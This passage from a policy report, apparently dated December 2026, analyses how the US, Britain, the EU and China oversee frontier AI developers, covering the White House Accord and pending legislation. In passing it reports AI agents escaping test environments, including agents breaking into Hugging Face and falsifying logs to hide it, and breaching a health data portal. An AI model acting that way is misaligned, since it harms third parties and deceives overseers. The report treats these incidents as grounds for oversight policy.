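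Computing is easier to measure. The administration's defence request for fiscal year 2027 includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk. Fortune reported in October, in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, what four companies planned for capital spending in 2026:

| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 | The Pentagon's $46 billion as a share |
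| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | About $220 billion | 21% |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion | 22% |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | 27% |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion | 32% |
| All four | About $740 billion | 6% |

At that rate the four companies spend $46 billion in a little over three weeks. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the companies' totals include non-AI spending. A state project would also need to match only one leading developer, and $46 billion would buy a very large data centre. But the companies spend such sums every year, and the chips from a one-time state purchase would soon be outdated.

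The Pentagon may not get the money either. It was part of a $350 billion package that Republicans planned to pass through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. House appropriators called that strategy "risky and uncoordinated". If the package has not passed by 3 January 2027, it will need support from the new Democratic majorities.

The government could take over existing computers instead of building its own. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act, read literally, might let a president direct so much computing to a state project that no one else could train a frontier model. Whether courts and Congress would allow this is disputed. Buying the developers would avoid that dispute but cost far more. At the valuations above, Anthropic and OpenAI together would cost about $2.4 trillion, or 1.6 times the defence budget the administration requested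 for 2027.

These costs favour a consortium or soft nationalisation over a state-run project, because private investors keep paying for the chips and officials still get some say over how companies use them.

### Forecasts of a takeover and events to December 2026

Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that frightening demonstrations of AI would change minds in Washington around 2026 or 2027, and that a government project would start between late 2026 and 2028.

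| Aschenbrenner's forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Frightening demonstrations, perhaps of autonomous hacking | GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest simulated network in every attempt |
| Heavy involvement by national security agencies | The NSA tests and uses frontier models, and the Director of National Intelligence leads a federal AI task force |
| The leading developers merge their work | No merger, though six companies signed voluntary commitments |
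| Congress provides trillions of dollars | The Pentagon has asked for $46 billion |
| Core researchers move to a secure site | No public sign of a move |

He was right about the warnings and about who would respond to them, which was far from obvious in 2024. The response has been much weaker than he expected, but his forecast period has two years left. The loosest version of his forecast, "some form of government AGI project", would be hard to prove wrong because he would accept an arrangement that looked like ordinary defence contracting. A merger or a secure site would be a clearer test.

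Another former OpenAI employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* with four co-authors in April 2025. In it, China nationalises its AI research in mid-2026 and concentrates it in one zone. The White House tightens security at the leading American developer but leaves the company in charge until October 2027. Then someone leaks a memo about a deceptive model, and the government sets up a committee of officials and company staff to oversee the developer.

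The projected Chinese takeover of AI companies did not happen on schedule. In June 2026, The Cairo Review described Beijing as steering private companies instead of seizing them. The events projected for the United States are not due yet, but something like the projected leak happened in November, when Axios reported on employees' fears about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. By early December, the US government had not announced a takeover or a joint committee in response.

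Industry leaders disagree about how likely a government takeover is. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said in June that he had been warning technology executives for six months that "we're going to be nationalized". Altman said in March that AGI might be better as a government project, but he did not think this was very likely on the current path, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

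The Cairo Review's forecast of gradually tighter control fits 2026 better than either takeover scenario. It lists four events that could push Washington to tighten control further: a model with an alarming new ability, a major advance that officials learn of too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a Chinese breakthrough. A model with an alarming new ability has already appeared, and military dependence has begun. A major advance may also have happened inside a company without officials noticing, and a rule requiring companies to report internal models would be a far less burdensome remedy for that than a takeover.

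## How Britain, the European Union and China involve their security agencies

American officials can put pressure on frontier developers because most are American companies. Britain is home to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. The EU's best-known developer, France's Mistral, is much smaller than its American rivals, so EU officials mostly regulate models that foreign companies sell there. China has several strong developers, and its ruling party can give them orders.

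| | Main bodies | Access to frontier models | What the access rests on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | AISI, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre | Many American models before release | Agreement with developers and, in practice, American consent |
| European Union | The European Commission's AI Office | Documents and, if needed, the model itself, for models on the EU market | Law |
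| China | The Cyberspace Administration, the armed forces and the intelligence services | Public chatbots before launch, and any open-weight model | Law and party control |

### AISI and GCHQ

The British government set up AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, then renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and narrowed its mandate. Under the new mandate, set out in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, AISI would study how AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit crimes such as fraud. It would not study bias or freedom of speech.

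AISI is a civilian body that works closely with the security agencies. It assesses frontier models with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and studies criminal misuse with the Home Office. It draws on the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, for its work on hacking. GCHQ has no public role like the NSA's power to decide which models count as "covered", so Britain mostly avoids the NSA's conflict of interest.

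The AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that AISI has more than 100 technical specialists. Mint's *AI oversight* reports that AISI received £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, compared with $10 million for its American equivalent. That comparison exaggerates the gap between the two governments' spending, because the NSA also tests models, using its own budget.

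Britain also uses frontier AI itself. In two pilot programmes, government experts used it to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of code across 18 departments. Narayan announced an urgent extension in October 2026, and said that AISI and the NCSC were helping to plan how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm.

### How Washington interrupted AISI's access

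AISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In August 2026, Narayan called this access "really, really unique" and said only the United States had the same access, according to IT Pro's *Reports*.

A month later the arrangement was in doubt. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* cited a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until American officials had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said the model was available only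 to certain American organisations. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

An American official told Politico that Washington wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. Officials had given much the same reason for the June order against Anthropic. The reason is weaker here, because AISI is a small government laboratory that was already handling unreleased models. Delay is also a risk for the United States, because a second group of testers might catch something the first missed.

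On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that Britain had kept its access after talks with the companies and the US government. The only model he named as being tested was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked how long the access would last, he said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. AISI has since published results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so the interruption was at most partial. But a developer can still refuse access, and the US government has shown that it may ask one to.

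### British plans for binding law

The closest British legislation is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was still before Parliament in early December 2026. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the bill would toughen security rules for essential services such as energy and water, extend them to data centres and IT contractors, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

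On 19 October the government proposed an amendment on AI incidents. Accounts differ on how much power it would give ministers. Smith (2026) wrote in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would let the government inspect AI companies and test their products anywhere in the world. Miller, who works in the security industry, described it in *Cyber security* as a power to gather information after an incident that results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Miller thought this far too weak, partly because companies would not have to report near misses. An MP asked the minister for an example of an incident the amendment would cover, and he said he might have to write to her with one.

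The two readings are compatible if gathering information can include inspecting a company. Much depends on secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers will write after consulting industry. But on Miller's account, the power applies only after something has gone wrong, so it would not give AISI a right to test a model before release.

Members of both Houses want to go further. Lord Tarassenko proposed amendments that would give AISI statutory powers, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. In the Commons, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The committee wants a new regulator that could require independent checks, pause risky training and prohibit a model's release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

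The committee would keep this regulator separate from AISI. This makes practical sense because developers may be less open with testers who can also punish them. The separation would work only if the regulator or AISI had a legal right to see the models. The committee lists the lack of such a right among ten weaknesses in British safeguards.

The government has not accepted the plan. According to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Narayan has said that ministers will legislate "wherever necessary", but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, found no new regulatory power, timetable or duty on developers in the October announcement, which came a week before the amendment. A separate bill to ban superintelligence comes from a backbench MP, Alex Sobel, and backbench bills rarely become law without government support.

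### The Five Eyes statement

Britain shares intelligence with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand in an alliance called the Five Eyes. In June 2026 the heads of the five countries' cyber security agencies published a joint warning about frontier AI. Six officials signed the warning because both the NSA and CISA represented the United States. The version published by New Zealand's NCSC, *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), is dated 23 June, and the American version is dated 22 June because of the time difference.

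According to the official text, NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), the agencies expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They asked business leaders to take five steps:

- disconnect systems that do not need to be online
- install security updates faster
- deal with old systems that no longer get updates
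- limit who can use critical systems
- rehearse for a break-in

The agencies acknowledged that none of this advice was new. Their forecast held up well, because reports of AI-assisted attacks rose sharply that autumn.

The statement contains no commitments by the governments, such as to share models, test them together or give one another notice before restricting access. The agencies urged organisations to use AI for defence, but Anthropic's strongest models had been offline since the Commerce Department's order ten days earlier, so defenders in London and Canberra could not use the model built for that purpose.

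### The EU's law on the most capable models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a set of duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. The European Commission can also add a model that falls below the line. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must then:

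- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce serious risks at the European level
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office
- protect the model and its hardware against attack and theft

These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained its powers to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, examine models and, if other measures fail, order a developer to withdraw a model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

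The developer of Heron, the imaginary American model from the discussion of EO 14409, could lawfully ignore the NSA but could not lawfully sell Heron in Paris without doing these tests. Publishing Heron's weights would exempt it from the American review but not from the European duties. However, the AI Act does not require approval before release. The developer runs the tests, and the AI Office may struggle to judge whether the hacking tests were hard enough, because it is a civilian regulator with no intelligence service to support it.

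The Act also applies only to models that reach the European market. If an American company offers a model only to chosen American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, the Commission probably has no right to examine it. Britain would have the same difficulty if it passed its own law, because setting conditions for sale to its citizens would give it little power over a developer willing to offer its model only at home.

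### Military and intelligence use in the EU

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor. This exemption follows from the EU's founding treaty, which leaves national security to each member state. The Act does not cover a system built for an intelligence service to sort intercepted messages, for example, but it would apply if the police later used the same system to investigate burglaries.

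The exclusion applies to systems, so it does not remove the duties on systemic risk, which apply to models. A company that sells a general-purpose model across Europe still has to test and protect it, even if one of its customers is an army. National law governs how the army uses the model.

As a result, there are up to 27 national policies and no EU body that oversees them. France has involved its security officials the most. Its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral in January 2026, which gives the military a domestic supplier that the US government cannot cut off. France's institute for evaluating AI works under the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security, so it is closer to the security agencies than AISI is. A smaller member state without a developer or a testing laboratory has to rely on its allies or on the companies.

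### What is known about Chinese state involvement

Information about China is much less complete, and the evidence for different kinds of state involvement varies a great deal.

Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration, which is also an office of the Communist Party. In practice, companies wait for registration before they launch, so the system is closer to licensing than anything in the United States. Much of it concerns political content. Models must uphold "core socialist values", but the rules do not limit their hacking ability. The rules also exempt research and products not offered to the Chinese public.

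China has no published rule that stops a developer from releasing a model abroad on the grounds that it is too capable. That may change. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese authorities have been discussing limits on overseas access to the country's best models.

Public notices also document military purchasing. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied 2,857 AI-related contract awards by the Chinese armed forces from 2023 and 2024. It found many private companies and universities among the winners, alongside the traditional state-owned arms makers. In October 2025 Reuters reported finding a dozen military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek's models, and one that mentioned Alibaba's. These tenders are evidence that the armed forces want the models, but not that DeepSeek helped, because its weights are public and a military unit can run them without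 asking the company.

The evidence on China's travel limits comes from press reports with unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear they would reveal secrets. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely. No published rule confirms either report, so it is unclear how many people the limits cover or which agency enforces them.

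Outsiders can mostly only infer how much access Chinese intelligence services have to AI developers' work. A 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and American officials often infer from it that the state can obtain any Chinese company's model on request. The inference is reasonable, because a company would find it very hard to refuse, but there is no public case of an AI developer handing over an unreleased model. There is also no public evidence of a Chinese counterpart to the NSA's classified tests, though one may well exist, since a government with several leading developers has an obvious reason to find out what their models can do.

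On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA made the most serious American allegation, accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that the agencies said this was probably done with "Chinese government awareness". Beijing called the accusation groundless. Awareness is a much weaker claim than direction. Even if the agencies are right, the government might have known about the copying and simply seen no reason to stop it.

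### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China first tried to hold regular talks on AI under President Biden. At a meeting in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). But that November, the two governments agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Trump's officials showed little interest in continuing the talks until Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which alarmed both governments.

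Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. In September they formally established it in Washington and added a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except for the name of the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese announcement still called it AI.

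The channel might be used to warn the other government when AI agents break into computer systems. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that in July nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If such agents got into a Chinese hospital's network, officials in Beijing might mistake it for an American attack, and a quick warning could prevent retaliation.

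Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how bad an incident must be before one side alerts the other. EO 14409 does not require such reports, so the US government could learn of an incident too late to warn anyone. A warning also reveals something about the model involved, which gives each side a reason not to send one.

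| Subject | What officials announced | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dialogue | Next exchange in November | Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Neither government appears to have described a separate session |
| Incident channel | Direct alerts about serious incidents | No published threshold, staff or procedure |
| Testing | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices | No published result |

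Bessent gave two different accounts of what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen about military AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version is much weaker because it would allow a drone to choose its own targets once a general had ordered the operation.

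### Whether rivalry rules out restraint

Many American officials argue that the United States cannot hold back because China will not, and there is good evidence for part of this argument. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Chris McGuire, another former Biden official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that the relationship allows.

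The American and Chinese governments have still agreed on some things despite their rivalry. They reached the nuclear agreement two years after Washington began restricting chip exports. The September announcement came less than three weeks after the distillation accusations, and the Shenzhen meeting went ahead in the same week as new American chip controls. Scholars at Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, complain that China has yet to publish clear aims for the dialogue, but argue that the Hugging Face incident made regular contact more important.

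All of these agreements required little of either government, so they are weak evidence that either would give up an ability it values. Neither wanted a machine to be able to launch its nuclear weapons, and a warning channel does not slow anyone's research. The lack of a more demanding agreement is also weak evidence that one is impossible, since the two governments have not publicly tried to negotiate one with inspections. Neither could currently check whether the other had stopped training a model. Britain has said it will explore how hardware could help verify claims about AI development, and that work would be more useful here than another statement of principle.

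Rivalry can encourage governments to limit foreign access to their models. Washington withheld models from foreigners partly because it feared Chinese access, and Beijing is considering limits on its own exports for what may be similar reasons. Such limits slow the spread of dangerous abilities to criminals as well as rivals. However, they do not slow development inside either country, and they make it harder for outside testers such as AISI to see the strongest models.

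## Voluntary commitments and binding law through the end of 2027

Federal testing of frontier models is voluntary, and six companies made further promises in the White House Accord in September 2026. Some states go further by regulating frontier developers. California already does, and New York and Illinois will begin in January 2027, the same month Democrats take control of Congress.

### Promises, audits and legal duties

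A developer's safety commitment can be a promise, a promise with an outside audit, or a legal duty. These differ in who checks whether the company complies and what happens if it does not.

| Commitment | Who checks | What follows a breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promise | The company | Bad publicity, if anyone finds out |
| Promise with outside audit | An auditor, usually one the company hires | A critical report, which the company may be free to keep private |
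| Legal duty | A public official, sometimes with help from auditors | A fine, a court order or, under some proposals, prison |

If an AI agent escaped from a test and got into a hospital's records, much as OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face in July, a company that had only promised to prevent this could decide for itself whether to tell anyone. An outside auditor who read the logs might discover the break-in, but would report it to the company. New York's new law will require a large developer to report the break-in to the state within 72 hours if it counts as a critical safety incident.

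Arnold & Porter warns that regulators or private parties could sue a company for deceptive practices if it ignores its public commitments, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could act if a listed company misled its investors. But they would first have to learn of the breach, and an audit report that is kept private would not help them do so.

### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the Accord on 29 September with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Before the signing, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, and Meta and OpenAI had reported incidents of their own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

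The text takes up one page and commits each company to four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and that keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives all these reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems

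The Accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting without signing. Microsoft has separately agreed to let CAISI test its models, so it has accepted some outside scrutiny without joining the Accord.

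President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in July and September 2023, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The main addition in 2026 is the auditor, but according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and nothing in the four layers requires it to publish the findings. Companies also choose their financial auditors, but the law sets standards for financial audits and requires listed companies to publish the results.

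The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the six companies and the White House announced several, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by that date to review compliance.

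These dates leave little time for a real audit. A company that hires its auditor on December 31 will have a month before its board committee meets, and the committee may be judging controls against standards that the company finished that week. The January meetings will probably show whether the companies have set up their controls and audits, but reveal little about whether they work. Outsiders will learn more if the companies name their auditors and publish at least a summary of the auditors' findings.

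### The legal definition of "Super Intelligence"

EO 14434, which renamed AI within the federal government, also gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence". He had to assess whether that definition should modify, expand or replace the existing one for AI, and list the changes other laws would need, according to the text quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*.

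The 60 days ended on 28 November. The White House does not appear to have published a proposal by early December, but the order does not require publication, so Kratsios may have submitted one privately. On 28 November, Trump complained online that a Fox News host kept saying "artificial". He wrote that SEC chairman Paul Atkins would soon make the new term mandatory, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*, but did not explain who would have to use it.

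The definition matters more than the name because other laws depend on it. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026) lists laws that a new definition could affect, including the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, the CHIPS and Science Act and the laws behind NIST's work on AI standards. If Congress replaced the present definition with one that covered only the most capable models, programmes for ordinary AI could lose their legal basis unless Congress rewrote those laws too. A Democratic Congress has little reason to change the definition, so it will probably last through 2027.

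### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill on frontier models, on 23 July 2026. It would require developers to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent audits. These duties would grow with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill covers only companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold Biden used in 2023.

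Obernolte and Trahan had published a much broader draft in June, with a section on frontier models that set out how such duties might work. It defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model would contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or acting harmfully without meaningful human oversight. Licensed auditors would have inspected the largest developers every six months, with full access to records and staff. Fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft would also have given CAISI $300 million over three years, about ten times its reported annual budget. Under the draft, a civilian agency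 would oversee frontier developers, whereas EO 14409 gives the leading role to the NSA.

The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order that suspends or restricts a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains. The power would therefore cover models that companies never release, and it would give the government a much clearer legal basis for stopping a model than the export rules it used against Anthropic in June.

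It is less certain that officials could have used this power against Claude Fable 5. If the bill uses the June draft's definition of catastrophic risk, the secretary would have had to find that a jailbreak threatened imminent harm on that scale. Anthropic's evidence that cheap models could do the same work would have been strong evidence against that finding. But the same official who wrote the June letter would have made the decision, so much would have depended on how closely judges examined it.

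The June draft divided Congress and outside groups. Two technology trade associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported it. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the consumer group Public Citizen and the union federation AFL-CIO objected to its limits on state law. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not serve as a basis for "productive dialogue". The narrower July bill drew more support, with 11 co-sponsors from both parties by November. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November committee hearing and a December floor vote on a package that included the bill, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

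After the midterm elections, Trahan began rewriting the bill. The version outlined in her 19 November summary would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. By the end of November she had released only the summary, so outsiders could not check how the new duties would work.

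### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently prohibit AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before release, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to the Associated Press' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

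This combines a ban with licensing, which EO 14409 expressly avoids. Landes (2026) reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, so the pause would affect more models and probably more companies.

The definition of superintelligence could cause trouble in court. According to Crowell & Moring's November review, the criteria include being able to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without authorisation, and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. Today's best models already speed up research, and GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardened network in every attempt. If meeting any one criterion were enough, the bill could prohibit products already on sale. If a system had to meet all of them, a developer might avoid the ban by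 making its model easy to switch off, which is arguably a good result.

A researcher on OpenAI's safety team and a software engineer at Google DeepMind publicly endorsed the bill, the engineer only in a personal capacity. In Congress, its support comes mostly from progressive Democrats, including co-sponsor Ro Khanna. Because the strongest models are American, the ban would delay the frontier for as long as Chinese developers took to catch up, even though an American law cannot stop them. Washington could use that time to seek an agreement with Beijing.

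Several other bills fall between these two. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would make companies keep a way to shut down their systems and let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would let people sue the operators and developers of AI agents over hacking. Senator Mark Warner, who may chair the Senate Intelligence Committee from January, has proposed a NIST-led process to test and verify models.

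### Divided government from January 2027

In the new Congress, Democrats will have at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. Any bill described above that has not passed by 3 January will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Democrats will be able to pass a bill through the House without Republican votes. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so Democrats will need four Republicans if they stay united. Trump can veto the bill. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need as many as 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if everyone votes.

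The superintelligence ban has almost no chance of winning that much support, and many Democrats may not want it either. The FRONTIER Act has a better chance because it began with sponsors from both parties. But the White House has asked Congress for a national law that replaces state rules, and the November revision would leave the strictest of those rules in place. The change may win over Democrats who disliked the original bill, but it would drop the provision that Trump and much of the industry wanted most.

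Trump's record suggests that he would resist new duties even if his own party proposed them. In February 2026 his staff told Utah's Senate leader that they were "categorically opposed" to a Republican lawmaker's bill on safety plans and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate. But the Accord that Trump signed says it may "make sense to codify these steps" over time. A short bill that put the Accord's four layers into law, with a penalty for ignoring them, would be harder for him to reject than anything now before Congress.

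Democrats could also attach AI rules to a bill that Trump needs. The annual defence bill is the usual choice, and the one for 2027 may already include chip controls. In his first term Trump vetoed the defence bill for 2021, and Congress overrode him, as Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) notes. Democratic chairs will write the bill for 2028 during 2027, so it is probably the best opportunity that year for a binding federal rule on frontier models.

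Investigations need neither Republican votes nor the president's signature. From January, Democratic-led committees will be able to question AI executives under oath, including about the testing framework that the White House has kept private. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming chairs are lobbying against one to protect their committees' jurisdiction. Members of both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to look into why AI systems malfunction and inform Congress.

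The elections gave members a reason to act. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. This is weaker evidence of support for frontier safety laws than it appears, because the question combined AI with data centres and many voters were worried about electricity bills.

### State laws and federal attempts to override them

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report an incident and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

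Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California passed laws in October 2026 to create a process for validating AI auditors. Anyone can currently call themselves an AI auditor, so this process could also help the other states and the Accord.

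Trump has tried to override state AI laws without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would displace conflicting state ones. Alan Butler of EPIC, the civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has this power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

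Butler is right that a president cannot repeal a state law by decree, though the Justice Department can ask a judge to strike one down. Pressure may also lead a state to weaken its law before any judge rules. Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one in May, while suits from xAI and the Justice Department were still pending. The three frontier laws have survived so far.

Congress could override state AI laws, because valid federal law prevails over state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on such laws. The FRONTIER Act is narrower, but as introduced it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These three areas are the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws. Trahan's office has said that the bill would move all three states' frontier rules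 to the federal level.

Under the November revision, federal law would set a minimum standard that states could exceed. If Congress gave companies five days to report an incident, for example, New York's 72-hour deadline would stand, but the federal deadline would replace California's 15-day one. It would be harder to judge whether a state law was "more protective" overall if it required audits less often than federal law but made companies publish the results. Trahan's summary leaves this unclear, and companies would probably take the question to court.

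### Arguments for and against binding rules

A company that delays a model to fix a safety problem may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. Voluntary commitments make this worse, because the companies that take them most seriously are put at the greatest disadvantage. A legal duty applies to every company above the threshold, including those such as Microsoft that did not sign the Accord. This may be why some industry leaders have asked for federal rules.

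Binding law also makes the government's own standards public. Unlike the June order against Anthropic or the unpublished testing framework, a published statute would let a developer know in advance what it had to do and ask a court whether officials had followed the law.

In the opening lines of EO 14409, as published in the Federal Register, the administration says America leads in AI because it refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". How much a rule slows development depends on its type. A company can publish a safety plan or report an incident without delaying a launch, but the Sanders bill would make it wait for approval before launching.

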